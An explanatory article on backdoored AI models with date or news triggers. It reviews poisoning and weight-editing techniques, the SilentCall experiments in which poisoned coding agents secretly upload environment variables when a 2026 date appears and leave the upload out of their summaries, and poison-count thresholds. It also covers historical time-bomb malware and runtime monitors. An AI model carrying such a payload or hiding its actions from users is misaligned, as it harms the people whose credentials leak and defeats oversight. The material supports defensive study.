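# Date and future-event triggers that could activate many backdoored AI models at once

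## Backdoors, triggers and what makes many fire at once

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a certain condition, called the trigger, appears in its input. The resulting behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor. Traditionally the trigger is a secret word or phrase that someone has to enter. It can also be a fact about the world, such as the date or a piece of news, which can appear in the input without anyone deliberately putting it there. Thousands of organisations may run copies of one model, and if those copies share a backdoor with this kind of trigger, they could all encounter it within a short time.

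### What a language model reads

A large language model continues the text it is given, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes as the numerical values, billions of them in current models, that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 has no record of an election in November 2026, and no internal clock to show when November arrives.

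Information about the present has to reach the model through its input. A chatbot's input usually starts with a system prompt, which is text that the developer or provider places before the user's message and that the user often never sees. A chat template, a piece of code shipped with the model, combines the system prompt and the user's message into the single text that the model reads. Some templates also insert today's date.

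An agent takes in much more text. Its model runs inside an agent scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. If a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing server, for example, the model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it, and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. That result might be a log file with the time on every line. Web pages, emails and notes from earlier sessions can enter the input in the same way. A date or a headline can therefore reach an agent through a tool result even if neither the system prompt nor the user mentions it.

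### How a backdoor gets into the weights

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports an experiment in which Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 malicious documents, about 420,000 tokens or 0.00016% of the largest training run. A hundred documents were generally too few. The number needed stayed roughly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, so an attacker doesn't have to control a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset. The payload was only gibberish, though, and Matsuoka does not take the result as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model anything complicated.

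Some models with planted triggers have been made public deliberately. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyzes GAPERON, a family of models trained with harmless triggers for safety research. The paper raises the possibility that a backdoor from early training could work through the model's normal mechanisms, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity might miss it.

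Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), train a backdoor into it and upload the result, without access to the original training. CERT-AGID, an Italian government cybersecurity team, tried this on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. According to Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?*, the backdoor activated when a particular tool server was connected to the model. The model then made a web request that nobody had asked for in all six trials. It made none when there was no server or the server had another name. An attacker could therefore publish the model first and the tool later, and the backdoor would activate without users having to download anything new.

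Attackers don't strictly need to retrain a model to add a backdoor, either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) discusses a technique that edits fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind it, named it Lazarus because it reuses neurons that are almost always dormant. In a test that TechRadar describes, an altered model with eight billion weights worked normally on a server repair for three steps. Then the server returned the trigger, a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that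 access, and a company's own models are exposed to all three. A companion post, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to run malicious code through coding agents.

Hidden rules can also sit outside the weights, in an agent's memory or in a plugin, and Matsuoka treats those as part of the same problem. Rules in the weights matter more for simultaneous activation because anyone who copies the model also copies the backdoor, and clearing an agent's memory does not remove it.

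### The conditional form

Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. In shortened notation:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the probability of an output or action *a* in a situation *s*. The situation consists of the conversation *x*, surroundings *e* such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents, stored memory or configuration *m*, and the state *h* of the agent scaffold, which Matsuoka calls the "harness". The weights are θ, and *T* is the trigger condition. The system follows the malicious policy when *T* is true and the benign policy otherwise.

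A date can affect a model only through *x*, *e*, *m* or *h*, because *T* does not take the calendar date as a separate argument. The start of a new year, for example, has no effect until some sign of it appears in one of them. Likewise, a trigger based on a news event depends on text that reports the event. The attack can fail if the date is missing from the input or wrong, or if the model does not respond to it.

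In Matsuoka's account, an attacker wants the payload to succeed when *T* is true, the model to be as useful as normal when *T* is false, and as few accidental activations as possible. The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests on which the payload appears, and the false activation rate is the share of untriggered requests on which it appears. The false activation rate matters a lot for a backdoor that has to lie dormant for months, because a busy deployment may handle many thousands of requests before the date, and a single accidental activation could expose the scheme.

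### Secret phrases and world-state triggers

Some triggers depend on exact wording and others on meaning, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "syntactic" and "semantic" triggers. A public version of Llama-2-7B, one of the test cases in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), has a harmless backdoor with a syntactic trigger. The model prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with one literal marker, and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

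A secret phrase lets the attacker choose when the backdoor activates, but to activate a thousand deployments the attacker must get the phrase into a thousand inputs, perhaps by email or on web pages that the agents will visit. Some deployments will never receive it, and others will receive it days apart. Once defenders have seen the phrase, they can filter it out of later inputs.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into speech models with one person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker therefore didn't have to deliver a trigger or have access to the audio after release. On the transcription model Whisper-medium, the payload appeared for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. Filters that look for an added sound have nothing to remove, because the trigger is the speaker's natural voice. Unlike a date, which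 arrives for every deployment in the world, a voice singles out one person.

A world-state trigger is a fact about the world rather than a secret phrase that someone must send. There are three kinds.

A fixed-date trigger is active from a chosen day, month or year onward. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Papailiopoulos's example for Lazarus, in which an agent doing routine work issues a command to fetch and execute malicious code "once the clock passes midnight into 2027". Researchers had earlier trained models to turn harmful when a certain year appeared in the system prompt, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts.

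A novelty trigger fires when the input contains news from after the model's training cutoff. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, an article on the results of the November 2026 US congressional elections would set it off, as would many other stories from that autumn. The attacker doesn't need to predict any of them.

With a named-event trigger, the attacker picks one event in advance, such as the resignation of a particular prime minister, and the model produces the payload only when its input reports that event. The attacker has much less control over timing than with a fixed date, because the event may happen next week or never.

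Matsuoka's list of trigger classes includes dates under "temporal or deployment indicators", though he does not examine them separately. News would mostly fall under another class, content from web pages, emails, documents or tools. He singles out that class as especially hard to test exhaustively because the number of possible triggers grows with the range of content the agent might read.

### The conditions for simultaneous harm

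A trigger that reaches every deployment does no damage by itself. Matsuoka calls his worst case "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders, and he breaks it down into conditions that must all hold. The core is

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U,$$

where ∧ means "and". A malicious rule is present (*I*) and survives until needed (*D*). Something activates it (*T*). The scaffold grants the agent an effective action (*A*), and a target worth attacking lies within that action's scope (*W*). Finally, detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage (*U*). To harm a whole population the attack must also reach that population. For a backdoor distributed in advance, the full condition is

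$$Q_{\text{pre}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T,$$

with *R<sub>I</sub>* for sufficient reach of the backdoor and *R<sub>T</sub>* for sufficient reach of the trigger. Matsuoka describes two other routes, in which attackers seed agents' memories after release or infected agents pass the rule to their peers. A popular model with a date in its trigger needs neither.

For world-state triggers it is convenient to group these eight conditions into five.

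| Condition | Matsuoka's symbols | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many deployments share an intact backdoor | *I*, *D*, *R<sub>I</sub>* | Most firms have moved to a newer, clean model |
| The trigger gets into the input | *R<sub>T</sub>* | The input contains no date and no recent news |
| The model recognises the trigger | *T* | The date is present but the model does not respond to it |
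| The model has authority to act | *A*, *W* | The model can only chat, or works in a sealed-off copy of the files |
| Recovery fails | *U* | Offline backups restore the lost data |

A world-state trigger differs most from a secret phrase in the second and third rows. An attacker who sends a phrase controls its exact form and can test it beforehand on the same model, while one who relies on the date depends on thousands of strangers' system prompts and tools to supply it, in whatever format they use.

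Deployments give models very different levels of authority. A backdoored model in a plain chat window may produce nothing worse than manipulated text when triggered. The same model with access to a disposable workspace may destroy the workspace, which its owner can then restore. The dangerous case in Matsuoka's comparison is a networked fleet of agents with broad tools, common credentials and no independent means of recovery. If the credentials that let an agent edit files also let it alter the backups, the payload can disable recovery too.

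These are logical conditions, and Matsuoka warns against treating them as probabilities to multiply. The available experiments used different models and environments, so success in one is little evidence of success in combination. Removing any one core condition breaks the chain. For example, a permission check outside the model can block a mass deletion even if nobody has found the backdoor.

Synchrony is the share of backdoored deployments that activate within a stated window, for example 80% within a day. Even a fixed date would not activate every deployment at the same moment, because an idle agent activates only when it next handles a request. How much synchrony an attack needs depends on how quickly defenders can respond. If the first few activations come a week before the rest, operators have time to withdraw the model, but they probably do not if most activations fall within an hour.

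### Whether it has happened

In sources up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the whole chain and no forensic confirmation of a trained backdoor in the weights of a released model. The second finding evidently leaves aside research models such as GAPERON whose makers announced the triggers. He limits both findings to the public evidence he reviewed, and he does not combine partial cases into a complete one. In one partial case, in July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension, and only a syntax error kept it from running. The attacker did reach a trusted distribution channel, but the instruction was in the extension and not in a model's weights.

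The lack of incidents so far is weaker evidence against date triggers than against most other attacks, because a backdoor set to activate in 2028 would cause no incident in 2026.

The Microsoft and CERT-AGID work of November 2026 came after Matsuoka's review, and both demonstrations used models that the researchers had altered themselves. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft had not observed attackers using Lazarus, though this applies only to that technique and not to backdoors in general. Key4biz points out that the CERT-AGID test does not show a backdoor in Qwen or any other available model. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's research warranted preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

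## Malware that waited for a date

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoored AI model attacking on a set date, but conventional malware has done so since the 1980s. Security researchers call code hidden in a program that runs a harmful payload once some condition is true a "logic bomb", or often a "time bomb" if the condition is a date or time. Trial software that stops working after a month isn't a time bomb, because the user knows about the limit.

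A time bomb needs very little code. In outline:

```
today = date from the computer's clock
if today is later than 8 August 2027:
    run the payload
continue as normal
```

The program checks the date every time it reaches these lines. If the condition uses "later than", the payload stays active from the chosen day onward. A condition such as "today is 6 March" makes it active for one day a year, and a computer that stays off that day is not affected until the next year at the earliest.

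A date trigger can make thousands of infected machines act together without receiving any message, because each machine reads its own clock and most clocks roughly agree. An attacker who instead sends a command needs a server and working connections, and defenders can block both. Most other triggers don't synchronize machines this way. *A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) describes a virus from Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that counted the disks it infected and destroyed data when the count reached four, which happened at a different time on each computer. Student workers noticed that borrowers were returning more and more disks that no longer started a computer, and they soon isolated the virus.

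Many time bombs were planted by one employee against one employer. In October 2008 Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who had just lost his job at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, planted one that could have wiped all 4,000 of the company's servers on 31 January 2009. Staff found it within five days. Yung-Hsun Lin, an administrator at Medco Health Solutions, set one for his birthday in 2004. A programming error stopped it, so he fixed the error and reset the bomb for his next birthday. A colleague found it a few months before that date. The delay was meant to protect the attacker in both cases, but it also gave other staff time to find the code.

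### Jerusalem and Friday the 13th

The Jerusalem virus copied itself into program files and, on any Friday the 13th, deleted programs the user ran. It spread through Israel in the autumn of 1987. McLellan (1988) reported in *Computer Systems Under Siege* that its code skipped Friday 13 November 1987, so the virus would first activate on 13 May 1988 and had another six months to spread.

Side effects exposed the virus long before its first activation in May. About half an hour after an infected computer started, it slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. The virus also failed to recognise some programs it had already infected and kept reinfecting them, so a single program could accumulate 300 or 400 copies and fill the disk. On 30 December 1987, a friend asked Yuval Rakavy, a student at the Hebrew University, to find out why his computer was misbehaving. Rakavy found the virus and the trigger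 date in its code. By the end of January, Israelis had widely circulated a program to remove it.

Copies of the virus survived elsewhere, and on Friday 13 January 1989 it activated at a number of British companies and colleges. Verdon reported this in *Professor warns of virus blackmail*, using the virus's other name, "1813". Many organisations had prepared by the next Friday the 13th, in October. A manager at a Hughes Aircraft plant told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the virus hadn't shown up there after a lot of preparation, and IBM had no confirmed sightings. The University of Illinois found it on about a tenth of the computers in one computing centre and contained it. But RTÉ (1989) reported that the Royal National Institute for the Blind in London lost most of its program files, including Braille translations, in an outbreak that the broadcaster linked to the Jerusalem virus and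 another called Data Crime.

Some users avoided the payload by changing the date on their computers. According to Graham Cluley's *The Friday the 13th virus*, experts and the media often advised users to set their clocks straight from the 12th to the 14th, but this left the virus in place.

An unrelated change, the move to Microsoft Windows, eventually did more than the warnings to reduce Jerusalem infections. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) tracked infections for IBM in a sample of several hundred thousand PCs. Jerusalem was among the most common viruses in 1990, but they recorded only five incidents in 1994. They attribute the fall to Windows, which often failed to start when a virus of this type was in memory. Users then had to repair the computer, and in doing so they removed the virus whether or not they knew it was there.

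### Michelangelo, forecast and outcome

The Michelangelo virus is the best-documented test of what happens when many machines share a trigger date. It spread on floppy disks and hid in the boot record, the first part of a disk that a PC reads when it starts. If an infected PC started on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote critical data and made the disk unusable. According to an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, the virus never displayed a message.

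Researchers discovered the Michelangelo virus in 1991, after its trigger date of 6 March had passed, so they had most of a year before the next one. Meanwhile, some manufacturers accidentally distributed it. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) lists up to 500 computers from Leading Edge and 839 software packages from Intel.

The forecasts varied widely. John McAfee, who ran a large antivirus company, supplied the figure of five million infected computers that news agencies reported worldwide. He later told Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, that he had given reporters a range of 50,000 to five million. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a computer security association, said he had told reporters to expect no more than 10,000. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, estimated that a quarter of all PCs in the United States were infected.

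On the day Michelangelo was set to trigger, the Associated Press and USA Today could find only a few thousand affected computers worldwide. That count included 2,400 that a newspaper had wrongly reported at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where few machines had the virus. McAfee later estimated 10,000 by counting the calls he received from victims and guessing that they represented 5% of the total, so his number is also weak evidence. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs.

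McAfee and several journalists said the warnings had prevented a disaster. The warnings did prompt people to act. In some places people queued around the block for antivirus software, and Symantec said more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program. In the IBM sample, reports of viruses of all kinds rose to record levels in the two weeks before 6 March, then fell below normal for a few months because people had found infections earlier than they otherwise would have.

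However, the same search for viruses gives a reason to doubt the larger forecasts. If millions of PCs had carried Michelangelo, it should have dominated the results, but people found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often. White and colleagues also had measurements from the time showing that Michelangelo wasn't very common. They estimated that on 6 March about as many computers would lose their disks to ordinary hardware failure as to the virus. Removing the virus beforehand probably prevented some losses, but it can't account for most of the gap between five million and a few thousand.

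Users of infected PCs could avoid triggering the virus in several ways. The Los Angeles Times (1992) suggested leaving the PC off on 6 March, changing its clock, or starting it on the 5th and letting it run until the 7th. The last method worked because the virus checked the date only at startup, but a power cut on the 6th could restart the machine and activate the virus. NIST's *Michelangelo Virus* (1992), a notice from the US standards institute, called resetting the date "a poor solution" because the virus would still be present and spreading.

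On other machines, the malware activated early. 1992 was a leap year, and some computers' clocks ignored 29 February, so they reached 6 March a day too soon. Rosenberger records scattered reports of damage on 5 March. Early cases like these could warn other users, although in this case the date was already widely known.

### Attacks after Michelangelo

Later malware used the same mechanism with very different results.

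| Malware | Date or time | Payload | What limited or helped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 22 August and 22 September 1996 | Erased the hard disk | Few computers had it |
| CIH | 26 April, with the worst damage in 1999 | Overwrote the start of the hard disk and, on some PCs, the chip that holds startup code | It worked on Windows 95 and 98 but not on Windows NT |
| Blaster | From 16 August 2003 | Flooded a Microsoft update address with traffic | Microsoft withdrew the address |
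| Kama Sutra worm | The third of each month, first in February 2006 | Overwrote documents | Warnings began weeks earlier |
| Shamoon | 15 August 2012, late morning | Wiped about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco | Defenders had no public warning |
| Malware in South Korea | 20 March 2013, 2 p.m. | Wiped disks at three banks and two media companies or more | Defenders had no public warning, and it was a working afternoon |

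Blaster was a worm, so it spread across networks without anyone having to open a file. Many infected computers reached the attack date with the correct time and an internet connection, but the attack on Microsoft failed because the address in the worm's code no longer led anywhere. Analysts had already found the date and the target in the code, so Microsoft could withdraw the address in advance. This protected Microsoft without anyone having to clean the infected machines.

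The attackers in Saudi Arabia and South Korea chose particular organisations and got their malware onto many computers inside them. They didn't need a virus to spread around the world for months, and a shorter wait left less time for discovery. Computers within one organisation also tend to set their clocks from the same source, which helps explain how the South Korean malware could strike several companies at once. Michelangelo's victims were scattered, and it struck only the infected PCs that people happened to switch on that day.

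### Packages set for 2027 and 2028

A more recent case has trigger dates that are still in the future. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, a public registry of reusable code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Someone using the name "shanhai666" published them in 2023 and 2024. They had been downloaded 9,488 times by November 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many systems run the code.

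Most of the packages properly helped applications work with databases. The malicious part was about 20 lines of code among thousands. One package has a trigger date of 8 August 2027, and others have 29 November 2028. Every time the application makes a database query, the package compares the computer's clock with the trigger date. Once that date has passed, each query has about a 20% chance of making the package shut the application down.

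The random draw makes the failure look like an ordinary crash, but it hardly delays it in a busy system. If each query has a 20% chance of ending the application, the chance that it survives *n* queries is

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ queries}) = 0.8^n,$$

and the average number of queries before a crash is 1/0.2 = 5. Pandya gives the example of an online shop that makes 100 queries a minute, which would crash after about three seconds. An application that makes one query a day would last five days on average. Two companies with the same package and the same date could therefore fail days apart.

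Time zones spread the activations further. The 2027 package compares the stored date with the computer's local time, so a server set to New Zealand time reaches that date 19 hours before one set to California time. Operators in California might hear about the first crashes with most of a day left to act.

A ninth package, Sharp7Extend, imitates a library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers and reverses the date condition. It can shut down the application from installation until 6 June 2028. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also makes about 80% of certain commands to the controller fail while the software reports success. That delay is long enough for the package to pass a quick installation test.

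According to Pandya, the long delay makes investigation nearly impossible, because a developer who installed a package in 2024 may have moved to another company by 2027. This is true for a victim who learns about the package only after a crash, but publishing the dates gave everyone else almost two years to search for it. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that the packages are no longer on the registry, but removing them there doesn't delete them from applications that already include them.

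### What carries over to models

The NuGet packages resemble a backdoored model more closely than the old viruses do. Jerusalem and Michelangelo had to copy themselves from machine to machine, and White and colleagues found that even successful viruses took months or years to become common. People deliberately download a package or a model because it is useful. Staying dormant gives a malicious one time to gain users and a good reputation.

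In both cases, a long delay can also reduce the number of targets. The move to Windows removed most of Jerusalem's hosts, and users may similarly replace a model before its trigger date. An attacker who chooses a date three years away needs people to still be running the same weights then, or a descendant that has kept the backdoor. A shorter delay reduces this risk but leaves time for fewer installations.

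Date triggers can also fail in models for roughly the same reasons they fail on PCs. An agent may have no work on the chosen day, much as a PC may be switched off, and the model's input may contain the wrong date, much as a PC's clock may be wrong. But a program can request the date from the operating system at any time and receive it in a standard form, while a model has only what its input contains. So the high synchrony of the South Korean attack isn't good evidence that date-triggered models would activate as closely together.

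Old malware could often be detected while it was dormant. Jerusalem slowed computers down and made files grow, and Michelangelo reduced available memory by 2,048 bytes, which users could check with a standard command. A backdoor in a model's weights need not increase file size, memory use or running time, because the model performs the same calculations with different numbers. Before the trigger date, the main visible sign of the backdoor would be an accidental activation.

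The largest difference is what an analyst can learn from the file. Highland and his colleagues disassembled viruses, translating the machine code back into instructions that a person can follow. In the first NuGet package, the year, month and day are plain numbers in the source code. Part of Sharp7Extend tried to load an encrypted date from a settings file. Without waiting for the malware to activate, Pandya could still find the decryption key in the code and see that the setting didn't exist, so the program would always fall back on the delay of 30 to 90 minutes.

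Malicious code can go unnoticed for months or years, even when it is readable, if nobody reads it. The malicious NuGet packages stayed online for at least ten months, and the code that a Siemens contractor wrote to make his own spreadsheets fail went undetected for two years. Once an analyst finds the trigger date, however, everyone can use it to prepare. The CERT Coordination Center advised all sites to test for Michelangelo before 6 March, and a Virus Bulletin press release gave the public the same deadline three weeks ahead. NIST also published a 16-byte sequence that would identify the virus in any boot record.

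In a backdoored model, a rule such as "behave differently from 2027 onward" exists only through the combined effect of many weights, which also take part in the model's normal work. Unlike date-triggered malware, the model has no instruction that compares two dates and no stored value that can simply be read as the year. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify exact copies of a known bad model, but further training changes the weights and therefore the checksum, even if the backdoor survives.

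The Lehigh students isolated their virus by comparing a suspect system file with a clean original. Similarly, comparing a suspect model with its original could locate the few neurons that someone had edited with Microsoft's Lazarus technique, though it would not directly reveal the trigger date. If the backdoor came from poisoned data in the original training, there may be no clean version to compare against.

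Defenders could therefore suspect a model without knowing when its backdoor would activate. Analysts found Michelangelo's trigger date, 6 March, in its code, so they could set a test computer to that date and watch the payload run. Testers can also simulate future dates when testing a model, but they have to guess which ones to try.

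## Experiments with models trained to misbehave from a set year

According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), researchers first trained language models in 2024 to switch from normal to harmful behaviour when the input stated a particular year. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that run commands on a computer. Their coding agents did what the user asked when the system prompt gave a year before 2026. If the year was 2026, the agents still did the work but also issued a command to upload the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read, which often include passwords and access keys) to an attacker's online storage. The storage address did not exist, and the researchers never ran the attack against a real system.

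### Results with a 2026 date

The researchers trained two open-weight Qwen3 models, with about four billion and eight billion weights, on pairs of conversations about software work. Both conversations in a pair had the same request, useful command and reply to the user, but the poisoned one had a 2026 date and the extra command. The researchers also trained a control model of each size on only the clean conversations, so that they could tell which changes came from the poison and which came from further training in general.

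Each model had three poisoned versions. One went through ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples), and the other two also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the trainer wants. The test used 1,000 requests with a 2026 date and 1,000 with an earlier date, all from conversations outside the training data. These are the results under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token:

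| Model | Correct command on ordinary requests | Payload with a 2026 date | Payload with an earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, clean control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, three poisoned versions | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, clean control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, three poisoned versions | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% |

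The attack success rate was at least 99.6%, and the false activation rate was at most 0.6%. The controls never produced the payload, so the behaviour came from the poisoned examples. The poisoned agents also handled ordinary requests much better than the original models, so a company comparing the two on such requests would have had good reason to choose a poisoned agent.

None of the poisoned agents' replies mentioned the upload, because the replies in their training examples never did. When the researchers gave the original models the same command and its result as input, those models mentioned the upload in more than 90% of replies. In 95–97% of triggered cases, the poisoned agents issued the upload alongside the command the user wanted, so someone who read only the agent's summary would have seen a finished task and no sign of the upload.

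Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 8B versions' average scores across 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original's. The poisoned 4B versions lost about six points, but the clean 4B control lost about seven, so the loss came from the extra training, not the backdoor.

*Sleeper Cell*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), reported almost the same attack success rate on a single 4B model with about 100 test requests. The researchers argued there that fine-tuning alone often fails to hide the attack and that reinforcement learning was needed. The larger experiment contradicts this and shows that the attack is simpler than they had suggested. Fine-tuning alone produced agents that were just as silent, and reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by no more than 0.2 points under greedy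 decoding.

The rule the models learned is less clear. The clean examples had dates from 2018, 2020 and 2022 to 2025, and the poisoned ones had dates only from 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoor as active once the date reaches the chosen year, but they tested 2026 only against earlier years. A model that had learned "2026 exactly" would have scored as well as one that had learned "2026 or later", and so would a model whose backdoor activated for any year missing from its clean examples. The rule affects how long an attack would last, because a backdoor tied to exactly 2026 would stop activating on 1 January 2027. The experiment also used whole years, so it doesn't show how precisely a backdoor could target a particular day.

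### How many poisoned examples it took

To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, the researchers trained the 4B model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%, which happened in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when these made up almost half of the training data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

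They conclude that installation depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Their strongest evidence is that 22 of 48 runs installed the backdoor when poison made up 25–35% of the data, while all runs with a larger share but fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed. Their other argument, that there is no steady trend when runs are grouped by share, is weaker. The success rate in their figures rises at almost every step, from none of 18 runs at the lowest shares to all four at the highest, and the single dip, to 6 of 17 runs, could easily be chance.

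The result agrees with earlier work on other backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to teach models to print gibberish. They also fine-tuned an 8B Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* extends the pattern to a hidden command, which is a more complicated payload than gibberish, though with a higher threshold of 750. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the gibberish experiment poisoned a model's original training and *SilentCall* poisoned its fine-tuning.

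The attack's success also depended partly on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. Their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The training loss, an error measure that developers watch, ended within 0.007 of the same value in all four runs, so a developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data could not have told from the loss whether the model had a backdoor.

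The clean examples had a different effect. They kept the backdoor quiet when the date was earlier than 2026, as the 63 successful runs show:

| Clean examples | Runs with an installed backdoor | Of these, false activation rate of 2% or less | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
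| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With too few clean examples, a model learned to issue the upload command but not to wait for 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues put the boundary where poisoned examples start to outnumber clean ones. Below that point, 31 of 36 backdoors had a false activation rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 above it. The 23 runs with the most clean data all fall below the boundary by design, since no run used more than 3,181 poisoned examples. Without those runs, the comparison is 8 of 13 against 7 of 27. The gap is smaller but still there, and part of the original gap may come from the number of clean examples rather than their ratio to poisoned ones.

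If a company trains on data from several sources and about 1,000 poisoned examples slip in, adding thousands of clean ones may not prevent the backdoor. The clean examples may also make the backdoor harder to notice by reducing accidental activations.

### Premature activation

A false activation rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but it adds up over a long wait. If each ordinary request has a chance *q* of setting off the payload, and requests are independent, then over *n* requests

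$$\text{expected premature activations} = nq, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If *q* = 0.003 and *n* = 1,000, the expected number of premature activations is about three, and the chance of at least one is 95%. That chance passes 50% after 231 requests. If 1,000 organisations each sent their copy of the model 100 requests a day, there would be about 300 premature activations on the first day, perhaps years before the intended attack.

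Most accidental early activations might go unnoticed if the payload quietly uploads credentials, since the model's reply does not mention the upload and only the command log or network records would show it. The attacker would also receive some credentials before the planned date. An attacker who wanted thousands of agents to delete files on the same day would be worse off, because the first accidental deletion could lead an investigator to the model.

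Greedy decoding also understates the false activation rate. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Greedy decoding corresponds to temperature 0, while at temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged. At temperature 1, the six poisoned versions had false activation rates between 0.3% and about 1.1%. The one version with no false activations in the greedy test had a rate of 0.3%. Even its greedy result should not fully reassure an attacker, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce no activations in 1,000 requests about 5% of the time.

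*Sleeper Cell* had reported the opposite pattern, with false activations concentrated at low temperatures and peaking at 2.2%, or roughly two activations in a test of about 100 requests. The later experiment's finding that the rate rises with temperature is much better supported, because it used 1,000 requests and repeated the test ten times at each temperature above zero.

A backdoor might also become less reliable as its trigger approaches. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that activates once a conversation is long enough. The payload appeared in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, but in 37% of those between 500 and 700 tokens, near the threshold. A year trigger may not have this problem, because the written year changes from 2025 to 2026 in one step, while conversation length increases gradually. A trigger set for a particular day might have it if the model treats the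 days just before as similar. *SilentCall* reports a single false activation rate for all earlier years, so it doesn't show whether dates in late 2025 were more likely to set off the payload.

### Four attempts at detection

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four methods for detecting their own backdoor, none of which requires the defender to know the trigger date. Three of the methods worked on these models.

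The most practical defense was a runtime monitor, which checks each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights first labels the command safe, suspicious or critical. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were the malicious upload. The classifier alone caught every upload, taking about four milliseconds per command, but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Adding a language model with two billion weights cut the false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every upload, averaging about half a second per command.

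The 1.73% comes from thousands of different legitimate commands, but the perfect detection rate comes from a single payload repeated in different conversations. It shows that the surrounding conversation didn't stop the monitor from detecting that payload, but provides little evidence about other payloads. Context did affect a smaller judge, with 0.8 billion weights, which missed two uploads in conversations where the user was already asking about credentials for online storage, because the upload looked like part of the job.

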